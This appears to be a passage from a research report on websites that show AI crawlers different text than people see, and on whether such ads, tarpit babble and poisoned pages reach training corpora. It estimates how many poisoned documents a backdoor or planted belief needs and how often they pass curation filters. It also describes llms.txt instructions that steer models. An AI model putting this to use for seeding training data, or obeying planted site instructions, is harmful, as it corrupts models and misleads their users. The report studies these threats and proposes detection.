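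Oasy, an Amsterdam company that sells a similar service, tries to meet this objection by keeping each ad short enough to stay together with its label. Its software detects AI bots on a publisher's site and shows them sponsored text that people don't see. Publishers get the tool free, and advertisers pay by the number of bot visits. In The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026), Oasy co-founder Choy Travers accepted that the practice resembles cloaking, but said that an AI company that strips off the label should be held responsible for the result. The Media Copilot disclosed that it uses Oasy on its site.

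Travers also makes an economic case for advertising to the bots. Chatbots answer questions from publishers' work without sending readers back, and he thinks only the leading publishers in each field will get paid licences. A site can either block the bots and lose its place in AI answers or admit them and get nothing in return. Advertising to them at least brings in some money. The complaint about lost readers is reasonable, but it is a better argument for charging AI companies for access than for telling their users something that a bank has paid for.

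Some marketers go further and defend cloaking by name. In *Quick Tip*, King (2026) argues that Google's rules bind only those who want to appear in Google, and that "ChatGPT does not have guidelines". He mainly proposes withholding text from AI crawlers. A company that has spent months on original research, for example, could show it to people and search engines but keep it from AI systems that would help competitors copy it. He mentions that a site could also add text for crawlers, but does not recommend it. Adding text would affect a model very differently, because the model could repeat the planted text rather than just lack a study's results.

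The label makes TIME's ads less deceptive than a seeder's hidden text, since anyone at an AI company who reads the stored page can see that they are ads. But the people most affected, TIME's readers and chatbot users, don't see the page or the label. The readers don't know that TIME serves crawlers ads for a bank, and the chatbot users may get the bank's claims as if they were TIME's reporting. If the concern is misleading the eventual reader, keeping the label attached through to the chatbot's answer would remove most of the objection, but no publisher can guarantee that alone.

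The case also shows that careless cloaking is easier to discover. Howard says TIME admits only about 70 approved agents, yet its server accepted a false agent name from an outsider's computer as long as the software looked plausible, so anyone who tried this could read the ads. If TIME had sent the ads only to published crawler addresses, Lane and Schmalbach would have seen nothing unusual, and their readers might have concluded that Digiday's story was exaggerated.

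### Markdown copies and llms.txt

A Markdown copy can be public and free of ads. According to figures King quotes, converting one of Cloudflare's blog posts to Markdown cut it from 16,180 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to 3,150, so crawlers had less to download and process. Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web* reports that The Economist was also experimenting with versions of its site for AI agents.

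In the more open arrangement, the server sends Markdown to any visitor that asks for it in its request, so a journalist can read the same text as a crawler. TIME didn't offer this. Lane looked for a way to request the Markdown version, a separate address for it, and a link to it from the normal page, and found none of them. An outsider could see it only by pretending to be a crawler.

Chen and colleagues used PARALLAX's Markdown client to compare the Markdown that sites openly serve with the page a browser gets. Among the sites where the two differed in substance, 19 addressed AI systems in the Markdown, mostly to point them to an index or explain what the Markdown was for. Three tried to steer the model. Two sites with technical documentation told it to trust the page over what it learned in training, and one company's site told AI assistants how to describe the company and which categories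 not to put it in.

Google's search advocate, John Mueller, doubts that AI systems need separate Markdown pages. Language models have read ordinary web pages since the beginning, he said in remarks quoted by PPC Land, so "Why would they want to see a page that no user sees?" In Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Mueller Calls Markdown-For-Bots Idea ‘A Stupid Idea’*, he also questions whether bots would treat a Markdown file as more than plain text or follow its links. In a February 2026 post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, search marketing specialist Lily Ray asked what would happen when the Markdown copies stopped matching what people see.

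A site's Markdown copy for crawlers can differ from its normal page without any plan to deceive. A newspaper might correct an article but forget to update the Markdown copy, leaving the old error in a crawler's archive. An AI company could avoid relying on the Markdown copy by fetching the normal page too, but it would then lose most of the saving that Markdown was supposed to bring.

An llms.txt file is a simpler way to address AI systems. It is a Markdown file at a standard place on a site, and it usually contains a summary and links to important pages. People can also open it in a browser. Chen and colleagues found one on 1,144 (17%) of the 6,648 popular domains that returned a page. On about 70 sites, the file also included instructions for models on how to describe the site, which of its pages to prefer over other sources, or which of its products to recommend.

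The researchers tested whether these instructions work by asking six open-weight models 118 questions related to 66 of them. Each model had the site's homepage and the relevant part of its llms.txt file, with or without the instruction. The instruction had a modest effect: answers agreed with it 56.9% of the time when it was there and 50.0% when it was missing. The agreement without it was perhaps because the homepage already said much the same thing. Warning the models not to trust retrieved text hardly reduced the difference. As with TIME's ads, the models had the text in their context when they answered, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have learned from it in training.

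Most text aimed at AI systems is also sent to people's browsers. PARALLAX found 77 sites where the pages sent to requests using AI crawlers' names contained phrases typical of text aimed at models, such as instructions to an assistant. On 76 of those sites, browsers received the same phrases.

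## Whether text served to crawlers reaches training corpora

TIME's advertisers have no way to find out whether their text entered a model's training data. Better evidence comes from people who object to AI crawlers and run programs that feed the crawlers generated pages, some of which are now in Common Crawl's public archive. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) traced such pages from the servers that generated them to the archive, tested them on rebuilt versions of four curation pipelines, and searched for them in a released corpus.

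### Programs that generate pages for crawlers

A tarpit serves crawlers an endless maze of generated pages. The best known is Nepenthes, which a pseudonymous developer released in January 2025 to waste crawlers' time and computing power, according to 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*. Each page contains dozens of links that all lead to more generated pages, and the server deliberately responds slowly. The same address always returns the same page, so the pages look like ordinary files.

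The pages can also contain babble for AI companies to train on. OSnews' *Nepenthes* quotes the developer's hope that this will speed up "model collapse", a decline in quality that can occur when models train on generated text. A Markov generator produces the babble by choosing each word according to what tends to follow the preceding words in a sample text, so short phrases sound natural but the page as a whole is meaningless.

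Nepenthes catches any visitor that follows a link into the maze, while Iocaine, released the same month, lets the site's owner choose who gets the generated pages. According to Iocaine's documentation, the owner sets up a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests on the site's behalf, to send garbage to AI crawlers and normal pages to everyone else. This is cloaking, although the garbage contains no message that anyone would want a model to learn.

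Zhang and colleagues ran Iocaine on their own machine and crawled it to see how long such a maze could occupy a crawler. Their crawl of an ordinary test site ended after 395 requests. In the maze, each request turned up more than four new addresses on average, and 5,053 addresses had not yet been visited when they stopped the crawl at 1,500 requests.

Futurism describes Poison Fountain, which appeared in the winter of 2025–26, as an attempt to sabotage AI models through their training data. Futurism also repeats a claim by a source of The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Participating site owners forward crawlers' requests to a central service, which generates a new document for each request. The documents contain deliberate errors and usually imitate technical documentation or source code. The developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between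 February and June 2026, and each took effect on every participating site at once.

Cloudflare took more care over accuracy when it built AI Labyrinth. *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) explains that Cloudflare adds hidden links to a customer's pages when it suspects that a visitor is scraping against the site owner's wishes. The links lead to AI-generated pages about real scientific facts unrelated to the site. Cloudflare chose real facts to avoid spreading misinformation. The decoys waste the scraper's resources and help identify it, since hardly any person would follow four such links in a row.

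People and verified crawlers don't get these links. If AI Labyrinth pages reach training data, they probably do so through scrapers that hide their identity or ignore a site's rules. Cloudflare still offered the feature in August 2026 (Cloudflare, *AI Labyrinth*).

Some site owners write their own programs. *Webmaster! It's time to serve slop to AI crawlers* (2026) describes running a tiny language model and sending its output only to visitors with a bot's User-Agent string. Soon after the blogger switched it on, the server's log showed a visitor following the generated links at about one a second. Every line of the published log gives the same internal network address, so the log doesn't show whose crawler this was. It also can't show whether anyone kept the pages.

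### What Common Crawl stored

Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl's archive for pages from sites that use these tools. They found 173 candidate sites in posts and comments on Reddit, where opponents of AI announce and discuss the tools, and narrowed them to eight that community members had publicly identified as serving generated pages. They downloaded every page Common Crawl had archived from those eight sites in its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, and counted only pages they had checked for generated text and found to contain it.

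| Site | Captures | Different documents |
|---|---|---|
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| Self-built maze on a blogger's website | 179 | 55 |
| Poison Fountain's own feed | 14 | 14 |
| Five other sites | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The self-built maze, which used a Markov generator, had many captures but few documents because it reused a small stock of pages. One page appeared under 13 addresses. In the Nepenthes maze, each address had its own text.

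The other five sites failed, mostly for mundane reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, and another rejected Common Crawl's requests as too frequent. A third needed a browser to fill in the text, so the archive held the page without it. A fourth served ordinary blog posts. Common Crawl had no record of the last, an independent Poison Fountain installation.

All three sites with archived output belonged to the tools' developers. The search found no archived output from anyone who had installed someone else's tool, but eight sites are too few to show that such installations never work.

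Zhang and colleagues also looked up two websites run by Iocaine's developer, one for documentation and one for sharing source code. Common Crawl had stored 4,353 different generated documents from them, almost eight times as many as from the other three sites together. The researchers left these documents out of their main count because nobody in their Reddit data had disclosed the two addresses.

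### How much got through the filters

To see how many of the archived pages would get through curation, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the published filters of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM-baseline, three corpora based on Common Crawl. They ran the archived pages through these filters, along with larger samples they generated or collected themselves. The table shows the percentage of documents that remained after filtering.

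| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived Nepenthes pages | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Archived pages from the self-built maze | 69.1% | 63.6% | not reported |
| Iocaine pages generated for the test | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Poison Fountain text collected from its feed | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Random Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The rates for random pages are low largely because the filters select English pages and only 28% of the random pages were in English. Of the random pages that passed the language check, 33.2% passed FineWeb's filters and 46.8% passed C4's. An archived Nepenthes page was therefore much less likely to pass than an ordinary English page, and a page from the self-built maze was more likely to.

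The self-built maze did well because of its page layout, since its text was no more meaningful than that of Nepenthes. Only the near-duplicate search in FineWeb's pipeline removed any of the maze's pages. But the 69.1% comes from just 55 documents, so the true rate for pages like these could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 80%.

Most of Iocaine's pages failed at text extraction, before any quality filter could reject them. The pages consist of titles, links and strings of words, with no article, and FineWeb's extraction software found no main text in 1,999 of the 2,000 tested.

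For code, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the data pipeline behind the StarCoder2 programming models. Code from Poison Fountain passed 93.6% of the time, compared with 95.0% for ordinary files from the code-sharing site GitHub. All ten archived Poison Fountain code documents also passed. StarCoder2's training data comes from public code repositories, not Common Crawl's archive, so the 93.6% applies to code that someone has uploaded to a repository. A page served to a crawler would have to reach the model some other way.

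### Why filters miss false content

Three members of the research team read 322 Poison Fountain documents and found at least one error in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the text samples. Of the audited code that got through the pipeline, 65.2% was defective, nearly the same share as before.

The filters can't catch these errors because they check a document's form, such as its language, its mix of words and symbols, how much of its text is repeated and, for code, whether the file looks like something a programmer wrote. A false statement can score the same as a true one on all of these measures. One Poison Fountain document reports a weather delay at a baseball game in the style of a normal news story, but one of the teams, the "Fort Worth Astros", does not exist. One code sample is syntactically valid but does the reverse of what it should, writing a blank whenever a value is present.

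Some filters even rated Poison Fountain's text above real web pages. Builders can remove gibberish by measuring perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily. The median for Poison Fountain's text was 31, compared with 42 for text already in FineWeb. DCLM-baseline uses a classifier trained to recognise good documents. When the researchers applied it directly, it accepted 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text and only 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, FineWeb's educational subset, also gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb's, perhaps because documentation resembles educational text.

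FineWeb's filters removed most of Poison Fountain's text. Almost all the text that the pipelines removed had failed a single rule, which limits the numbers and symbols on a page and doesn't check accuracy. Genuine technical documentation failed that rule even more often, and only 0.3% of the real documentation that the researchers tested got through FineWeb's filters. Of the 27 audited Poison Fountain texts that got through, 23 contained errors.

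The same weakness shows up with other poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues tested three published training sets that earlier researchers had designed to corrupt models, along with the clean original of each. The shares of poisoned and clean examples that passed never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests a larger share of the poisoned examples passed.

Tarpits fill whole pages with nonsense, so a seeder's sensible paragraph in a genuine article would probably be harder still to filter out.

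Checking the content itself takes more work. The researchers asked six language models to label the same 322 documents, using the instructions they had written for people. The best model scored 0.57 for agreement with the human labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The human readers scored 0.92 with one another. The models did worst on errors that require reading the whole document, such as broken logic. The models tested were mostly small or from 2025, so today's strongest models might do better, but they would cost much more per page.

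### One maze page in FineWeb

FineWeb's released version covers Common Crawl's monthly crawls up to June 2025. Of the three captured sites, only the Nepenthes maze was in the archive by then, with 53 pages from four crawls. Zhang and colleagues searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those crawls and found one of the 36 maze pages that the two crawls had captured.

The page is Markov babble, with phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". FineWeb's language filter scored it as English with 98.5% confidence. The timestamp on FineWeb's copy matches Common Crawl's record to the second, so both copies come from the same visit.

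One page is also about what the filter tests predict, since 3.0% of 36 is 1.1. The agreement suggests the rebuilt pipeline behaves much like the original, though a single page can't confirm the rate. The result also doesn't show that any model learned from the page. The researchers did not train models on the tools' output, and they had no access to the private pipelines that AI companies use.

The same search would be much harder for text from Poison Fountain. Every error the human readers confirmed appeared only once in the 2,000 documents collected, because the service generates new text for each request. Searching a corpus for a known error would therefore find nothing, even if the corpus contained thousands of other documents from the service.

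### Whether text withheld from people gets in

Anyone could visit the three captured sites. Poison Fountain serves its feed to any visitor, and a person can open the Nepenthes maze in an ordinary browser. The captures therefore show that generated text can get into a training corpus, but not that text withheld from people can.

Hiding text from human visitors probably doesn't affect whether it reaches a training corpus once a crawler has stored it, because the filters process only the stored copy. It is uncertain whether sites have sent CCBot text that they hid from people, and whether any such text is in the archive.

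The 4,353 Iocaine documents suggest that text served only to crawlers has entered Common Crawl. People presumably visit the developer's documentation site to read documentation, so if the developer runs Iocaine as its instructions describe, they would have received normal pages while Common Crawl's crawler received garbage at the same addresses. Zhang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and confirming it would take browser copies of the same pages from around the same time. Even if it is correct, the garbage was probably useless for planting content in training data, since none of the 2,000 Iocaine pages in their test passed FineWeb's filters.

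No published study, including that of Chen and colleagues, appears to have searched Common Crawl for cloaked pages. The closest work is the IETF's *Web Crawl Refusals*, a set of slides on late-2023 research into sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. The researchers found that blocking was already reducing the archive's coverage before the recent growth in AI crawling, but they did not look for altered pages.

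Marked text would give a more direct test. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) describes an experiment on 20 websites to identify AI companies' scrapers using canary tokens, unique strings that reveal their origin if they turn up elsewhere. A researcher could serve one harmless token to CCBot and another to browsers, wait for a corpus that uses CCBot's crawl, and search it for both.

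### Earlier ways of getting planted data into a dataset

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could get altered data into a training set, which earlier research on data poisoning had mostly taken for granted. Many image datasets were lists of web addresses with captions, and each user had to download the pictures. Some of the listed domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and supply different pictures. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries.

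The researchers bought several expired domains to see whether people were still downloading the datasets, and returned an error to every request for an image. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also checked two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures, and found no sign of a real attack. The one suspicious domain belonged to a reseller who was showing adverts.

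As with cloaking, one address gave different material to different readers, here because they visited at different times. Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset makers publish a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, so that users could check that they had received the original. A hash would not expose a cloaked page, because the dataset's maker would calculate it from a copy that already contained the planted text.

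Carlini and colleagues also showed that an attacker could edit Wikipedia shortly before one of its regular snapshots, which many training corpora use. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot would keep the altered version. Very few people would see the edit, and the attacker would not need to control a server or recognise a crawler.

### How many planted pages it might take

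The best-known estimate of how much planted text an attack needs comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They planted a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. In their main experiment, the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise.

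They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document started like an ordinary one, then contained the trigger and a stretch of random text. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably broken.

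Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, but 250 worked at every model size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The researchers found the same pattern when they taught a model to switch from English to German after a trigger.

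The researchers put their documents straight into the training data. A seeder would have to get them through a crawl and a curation pipeline first. If a share $s$ of documents survives curation, the seeder needs the crawler to store about $250/s$ different documents:

$$\frac{250}{0.030}\approx 8{,}300 \qquad\qquad \frac{250}{0.691}\approx 360$$

The larger figure uses the FineWeb survival rate of the archived Nepenthes pages, and the smaller one uses that of the self-built maze. Both figures count distinct documents, so duplicates increase the number of captures needed. At the self-built maze's rate of duplication, 360 documents would take nearly 1,200 captures. Nepenthes pages are duplicated so rarely that the larger figure would rise only to about 8,600 captures.

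Common Crawl stored 495 distinct documents from the Nepenthes maze in six months, and 55 from the self-built one. At that pace, a single site would need about eight years to supply enough documents at the Nepenthes survival rate, or a little over three years at the self-built maze's rate. A seeder with many sites, or with one that Common Crawl visits more thoroughly, could be much quicker. These estimates are rough because none of the pages contained a trigger, and nobody knows whether pages that did would survive at the same rates.

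Even a successful backdoor might not last until the model's release. After initial training on web text, companies train models further to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this later training, and they describe earlier findings as inconclusive. In their language-switching experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

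### A backdoor is not a belief

Most seeders would want to change a model's answers to everyone, not just to people who type a secret phrase. Changing the model's persona, the character it shows across all kinds of conversations, would be broader still. Souly and colleagues tested neither, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents.

Changing a model's belief would probably be harder than planting a trigger. A trigger can be a string that appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns what follows it only from the planted documents. A planted claim that a car is safe has to compete with crash tests, reviews and owners' complaints. A few documents might still be enough on a subject with few other sources.

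An experiment with medical misinformation comes closer to what a seeder wants, because it used false claims and no secret phrase. According to AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025), researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with false medical statements. That is about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. The models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to repeat harmful errors, yet scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

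How worrying that is depends on whether false claims work like the backdoors, where a fixed number of documents was enough, or need a fixed share of the training data. If they need a 0.001% share and a company trains a model on ten trillion tokens, a seeder would need 100 million planted tokens in the data, or about 60,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. For that many to survive at the self-built maze's rate, the crawler would have to store about 86,000 different documents, and at the Nepenthes rate about two million. If a fixed number is enough, the seeder might need only a few hundred or a few thousand documents.

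## Whether hiding text from people helps someone who seeds training data

Someone who wants to seed a corpus with anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of documents can publish them openly or show them only to crawlers. Hiding the documents keeps them from people who would object, but it takes more work and gives up some advantages of open publication.

### The missing witness

A search spammer has to show the scam to people, who can report it. Chen and colleagues argue that AI agents remove this safeguard. Search cloaking "had a witness in the user who clicked through", but someone who sends an agent to read a page sees only the agent's answer. That person could still open the page and notice a difference. Training removes even this chance, because a training crawler brings no visitor and the model's answers don't normally show which pages it learned from. Chen and colleagues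 studied agents, so applying their argument to training is an inference, though a fairly safe one.

Hiding the text could also protect the site's reputation. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the pro-Russian Pravda network in February 2024, and model builders could then exclude it by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a data pipeline that drops domains sanctioned under EU law, including Pravda's. If a respected site looked normal to every human visitor, nobody would have a reason to put it on an exclusion list.

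The seeder still leaves traces. The crawler's operator has a copy of the text, and an administrator or investigator may find the cloaking software on the server.

### What open publication achieves

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected case of seeding, and it publishes openly. Its sites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels in many languages. According to ISD's *Link by link*, it has published more than 5.8 million articles through 87 sites; other counts give 150 or more than 190 sites. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

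Crawlers have collected the Pravda network's pages without any cloaking. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 articles from the English-language site in Common Crawl's archive in November 2024 and, a year later, about 40,000. The site's robots.txt file and its sitemap, a list of its pages for crawlers, made collection easier. The articles are a tiny share of the roughly two billion pages in each crawl. But about a third of ordinary English pages passed the FineWeb filters that Zhang and colleagues rebuilt, and at that rate about 13,000 of the articles would pass too.

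Nobody has shown that a model learned from those articles. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the Pravda material appeared. DFRLab gave the model the first sentence of older propaganda articles and checked whether it continued with the original text. The model reproduced one article almost word for word. The Russian state broadcaster RT had published that article in January 2023, and it made false claims about biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times.

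The archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of the sites run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce Doppelgänger's articles. Archiving a text doesn't guarantee that a model will memorise it. Meta may still have trained on the pages, since a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

There is stronger evidence that openly published state media can influence models through training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, and found passages matching media scripted or curated by the Chinese state in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%. They also trained Meta's Llama 2 further on such media. After 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked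 in Chinese. The same number of documents scattered through a full training run might have much less effect.

Studies of chatbots' answers have cast doubt on the Pravda network's influence. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard hadn't published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. ("LLM grooming" means flooding the web with text so that language models absorb it.)

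Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to four chatbots several times, from Britain and from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported disinformation and 34 (8%) referred to Pravda sites. Almost all of those references came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers concluded that these gaps, which they call data voids, explain the results better than deliberate manipulation does. But both explanations could be true, because a seeder's text would face the least competition on a subject nobody else has covered.

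Larger studies from late 2026 also found that the Pravda network had little influence. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time. The network supplied only 1% of the hostile citations, while Russia's openly official media and institutions dominated.

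*Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes an audit of nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to questions about Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the researchers drew the questions from the propaganda itself.

These audits don't isolate the effect of training, because the chatbots could cite web pages. An answer might reflect training, pages retrieved for the question, or both. The results still give a seeder little reason to think hiding would have made Pravda more effective. If the network has little influence because better sources outweigh it, they would outweigh hidden text too. Hiding would help more if AI companies had excluded Pravda's domains from training and the seeder could place the text on a site they trusted.

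Most people who write for AI systems don't seem to hide the text. Of the 77 sites where Chen and colleagues found phrases typical of text addressed to models, 76 showed them to browsers too. But the count doesn't show how often anyone plants hidden claims, because such claims needn't contain those phrases.

### Which sites let AI crawlers in

Someone who seeds training data openly may also benefit because reputable publishers are blocking AI crawlers. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,299 reputable news sites with 672 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They read each site's robots.txt file, then requested homepages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers to see which sites refused.

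| | Reputable news sites | Misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disallow at least one AI crawler in robots.txt | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named in robots.txt | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Refuse a visitor calling itself ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Refuse a visitor calling itself Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |

The first two rows cover only sites that have a robots.txt file. About a quarter of the misinformation sites had none, and crawlers may treat a missing file as permission to fetch everything. The gap in robots.txt rules also widened between September 2023 and May 2025. The share of reputable sites that disallowed at least one AI crawler rose from 23% to nearly 60%, while the share of misinformation sites that did so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

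Most misinformation sites don't ask AI crawlers to stay away, so their owners don't need cloaking to get their pages collected. This doesn't show that the owners want to influence models. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues suggest that some may be unaware of AI crawlers or lack the technical skill to restrict them. A quarter of the misinformation sites refused a visitor calling itself ClaudeBot. An owner trying to reach Anthropic's training data would have little reason to do that, unless the site admits the real crawler and refuses imitations.

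The researchers couldn't see which sites companies had used for training, and they didn't check whether crawlers obeyed the rules. They also didn't compare the text that sites sent to different visitors, so a site that gave ClaudeBot an altered article would count as allowing the crawler. Their figures therefore can't show whether misinformation sites cloak.

Evidence from actual corpora supports the same conclusion, at least for state media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched the FineWeb corpora for articles from public broadcasters and government outlets. Outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The last sharp rise began in late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold. The paper attributes this drop to publishers opting out of crawling.

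State media as a whole also fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that controlled outlets' share of all pages grew only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, while independent outlets' share fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%, so the main change was the loss of independent reporting. The "controlled" label is also broad enough to include Al Jazeera and Voice of America. Li and colleagues applied their 2025 labels to every year. With labels from 2022, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 33% to 82%.

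### What a seeder gives up by hiding

Someone who publishes a false claim openly can call it an opinion or a mistake. That defence is much weaker if the site showed the claim to GPTBot but not to human readers. An extra paragraph about a product or a war is hard to explain as a technical adjustment. This disadvantage is an inference, and it matters only if someone obtains both versions of the page and can trace the site to its owner.

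If the crawler is CCBot, the planted copy stays in Common Crawl's public archive, where the seeder can't quietly correct it later. The seeder could keep the copy out of the archive by excluding CCBot, but then it wouldn't reach any corpus built from the archive.

Cloaked text may not reach training data collected without a declared crawler. A company that licenses a publisher's articles may receive them directly, without crawling the page, and would then get the planted text only if the publisher also put it in the licensed copy. Undeclared scrapers would miss the text too, because a server that checks for GPTBot's name or IP addresses would send them the ordinary page.

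Crawler operators have a reason to stop identifying their crawlers. Chen and colleagues sent requests from a university network using a program that identified itself as an AI crawler, and 61% of the refusals disappeared when the same program identified itself as Chrome. They cite a report that one AI vendor had already switched to a generic browser name. Nobody has measured how much training data comes from licences or undeclared scrapers, so it is unknown how much a seeder loses by showing text only to declared crawlers.

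Open text can also influence chatbots through live search, which may explain most of the Pravda citations in the audits. Text shown only to training crawlers can't influence them this way. A seeder could also show it to AI search crawlers, but then a user who followed a citation might notice that the claim was missing from the page.

The largest loss from hiding text is probably the copies other people would have made, and this loss has the best evidence behind it. People can't quote or repost a paragraph they never see, so a seeder who hides text has to supply every copy. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say* reports that only about 12% of the documents in Waight and colleagues' matches came from known government or news domains. The rest included reposts and ordinary web pages. ISD similarly found hundreds of web pages that cite Pravda articles.

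Leaving the text online could make up for part of this loss. FineWeb's builders removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a page can enter the corpus several times. Li and colleagues found 118 million state-media articles in the corpora, a count that would fall to 58 million with duplicates removed throughout, so each article appeared about twice on average. Repeated crawling could also put several copies of a hidden paragraph into a corpus if it is on a stable site.

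### Three seeders with different reasons to hide

How much hiding the text helps depends on who would otherwise see it and what they could do about it. It would help an advertiser on a known site, an intruder on a hacked one and the owner of a network of throwaway sites to different degrees.

An advertiser on a known site can hide long promotional passages from readers while using the publisher's good name, as the buyers of TIME's crawler-only ads did. But anyone who discovers the text can easily trace it to the publisher and the brand. TIME and its advertisers accepted that by labelling the ads.

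The advertiser can also seed training data openly, through press releases. DFRLab got the Llama model to reproduce, almost word for word, a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about a documentary on the Iraq War. When given the names of some companies, the model also supplied phone numbers and web addresses from their press releases. This shows that paid announcements can reach training data without cloaking, though one older model's recall doesn't prove that they change opinions about a product. If the advertiser's claim is accurate, hiding it probably gains little beyond a tidier page.

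An intruder has more to gain from hiding text. If they add a strange paragraph to a hospital's or newspaper's website, the owner may notice and delete it. Showing the paragraph only to crawlers could keep it online longer and let it benefit from the site's reputation. The search spammers studied in *Juice* used the same kind of concealment to keep control of individual hacked sites for months. Finding both versions of a page would prove that someone tampered with the site but wouldn't identify the intruder.

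It is not known whether intruders have used hacked sites to get text into training data. The four sites where Chen and colleagues found AI-only text all seem to have published it deliberately, but the study's method would have missed text shown only to real crawlers. An intruder needs a site that is respected and open to crawlers. By May 2025, 53% of the reputable news sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues followed disallowed GPTBot and 48% disallowed CCBot, so breaking into many of them would not help an intruder who didn't also change the site's crawler rules.

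The owner of a network of throwaway sites probably gains the least from hiding text. They have no reputation to protect and few regular readers who might complain, and publishing openly lets other people find, link to and copy the text. Hiding it could delay investigators from identifying the network and model builders from excluding its domains. But the owner would need a harmless version of every site to show people, and investigators who found one cloaked site could look for others on neighbouring addresses, as Wang and Ma did with search spam. It would probably be cheaper to buy new domains when the old ones are blocklisted.

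## How corpus builders could check for cloaking

A list of banned domains helps only against domains someone has already discovered, and curation filters are easy to pass. Zhang and colleagues raised the share of tarpit pages that passed curation from 16.4% to 91.9% with one small punctuation change. To find text served only to crawlers, a corpus builder has to know what people receive at the same address.

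Researchers have tested most parts of such a check separately, some on search spam and some with AI crawlers' names. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole procedure on a training crawl.

### A comparison crawl, step by step

The crawler's own operator is in the best position to run the check, because it can compare pages while it collects them:

1. Choose the sites to check, and pick pages at random from those the crawler is about to visit.
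2. Fetch each page as an ordinary browser just before the crawler's visit and again just after it.
3. Set aside refusals and sign-in pages, which leave nothing to compare.
4. Use the two browser copies to measure churn. Flag the page if the crawler received more text that neither browser copy contains than churn would explain.
5. Repeat the sequence for the flagged pages a few days later, and keep those that differ again.
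6. Read the remaining differences, then drop the page or the whole site from the corpus.

The second browser copy is worth fetching. When Chen and colleagues used only one Chrome copy and kept false alarms just as rare, the share of planted changes they caught fell from 97% to 77%. Keeping the visits only a minute or two apart also helps, because it leaves little time for honest edits.

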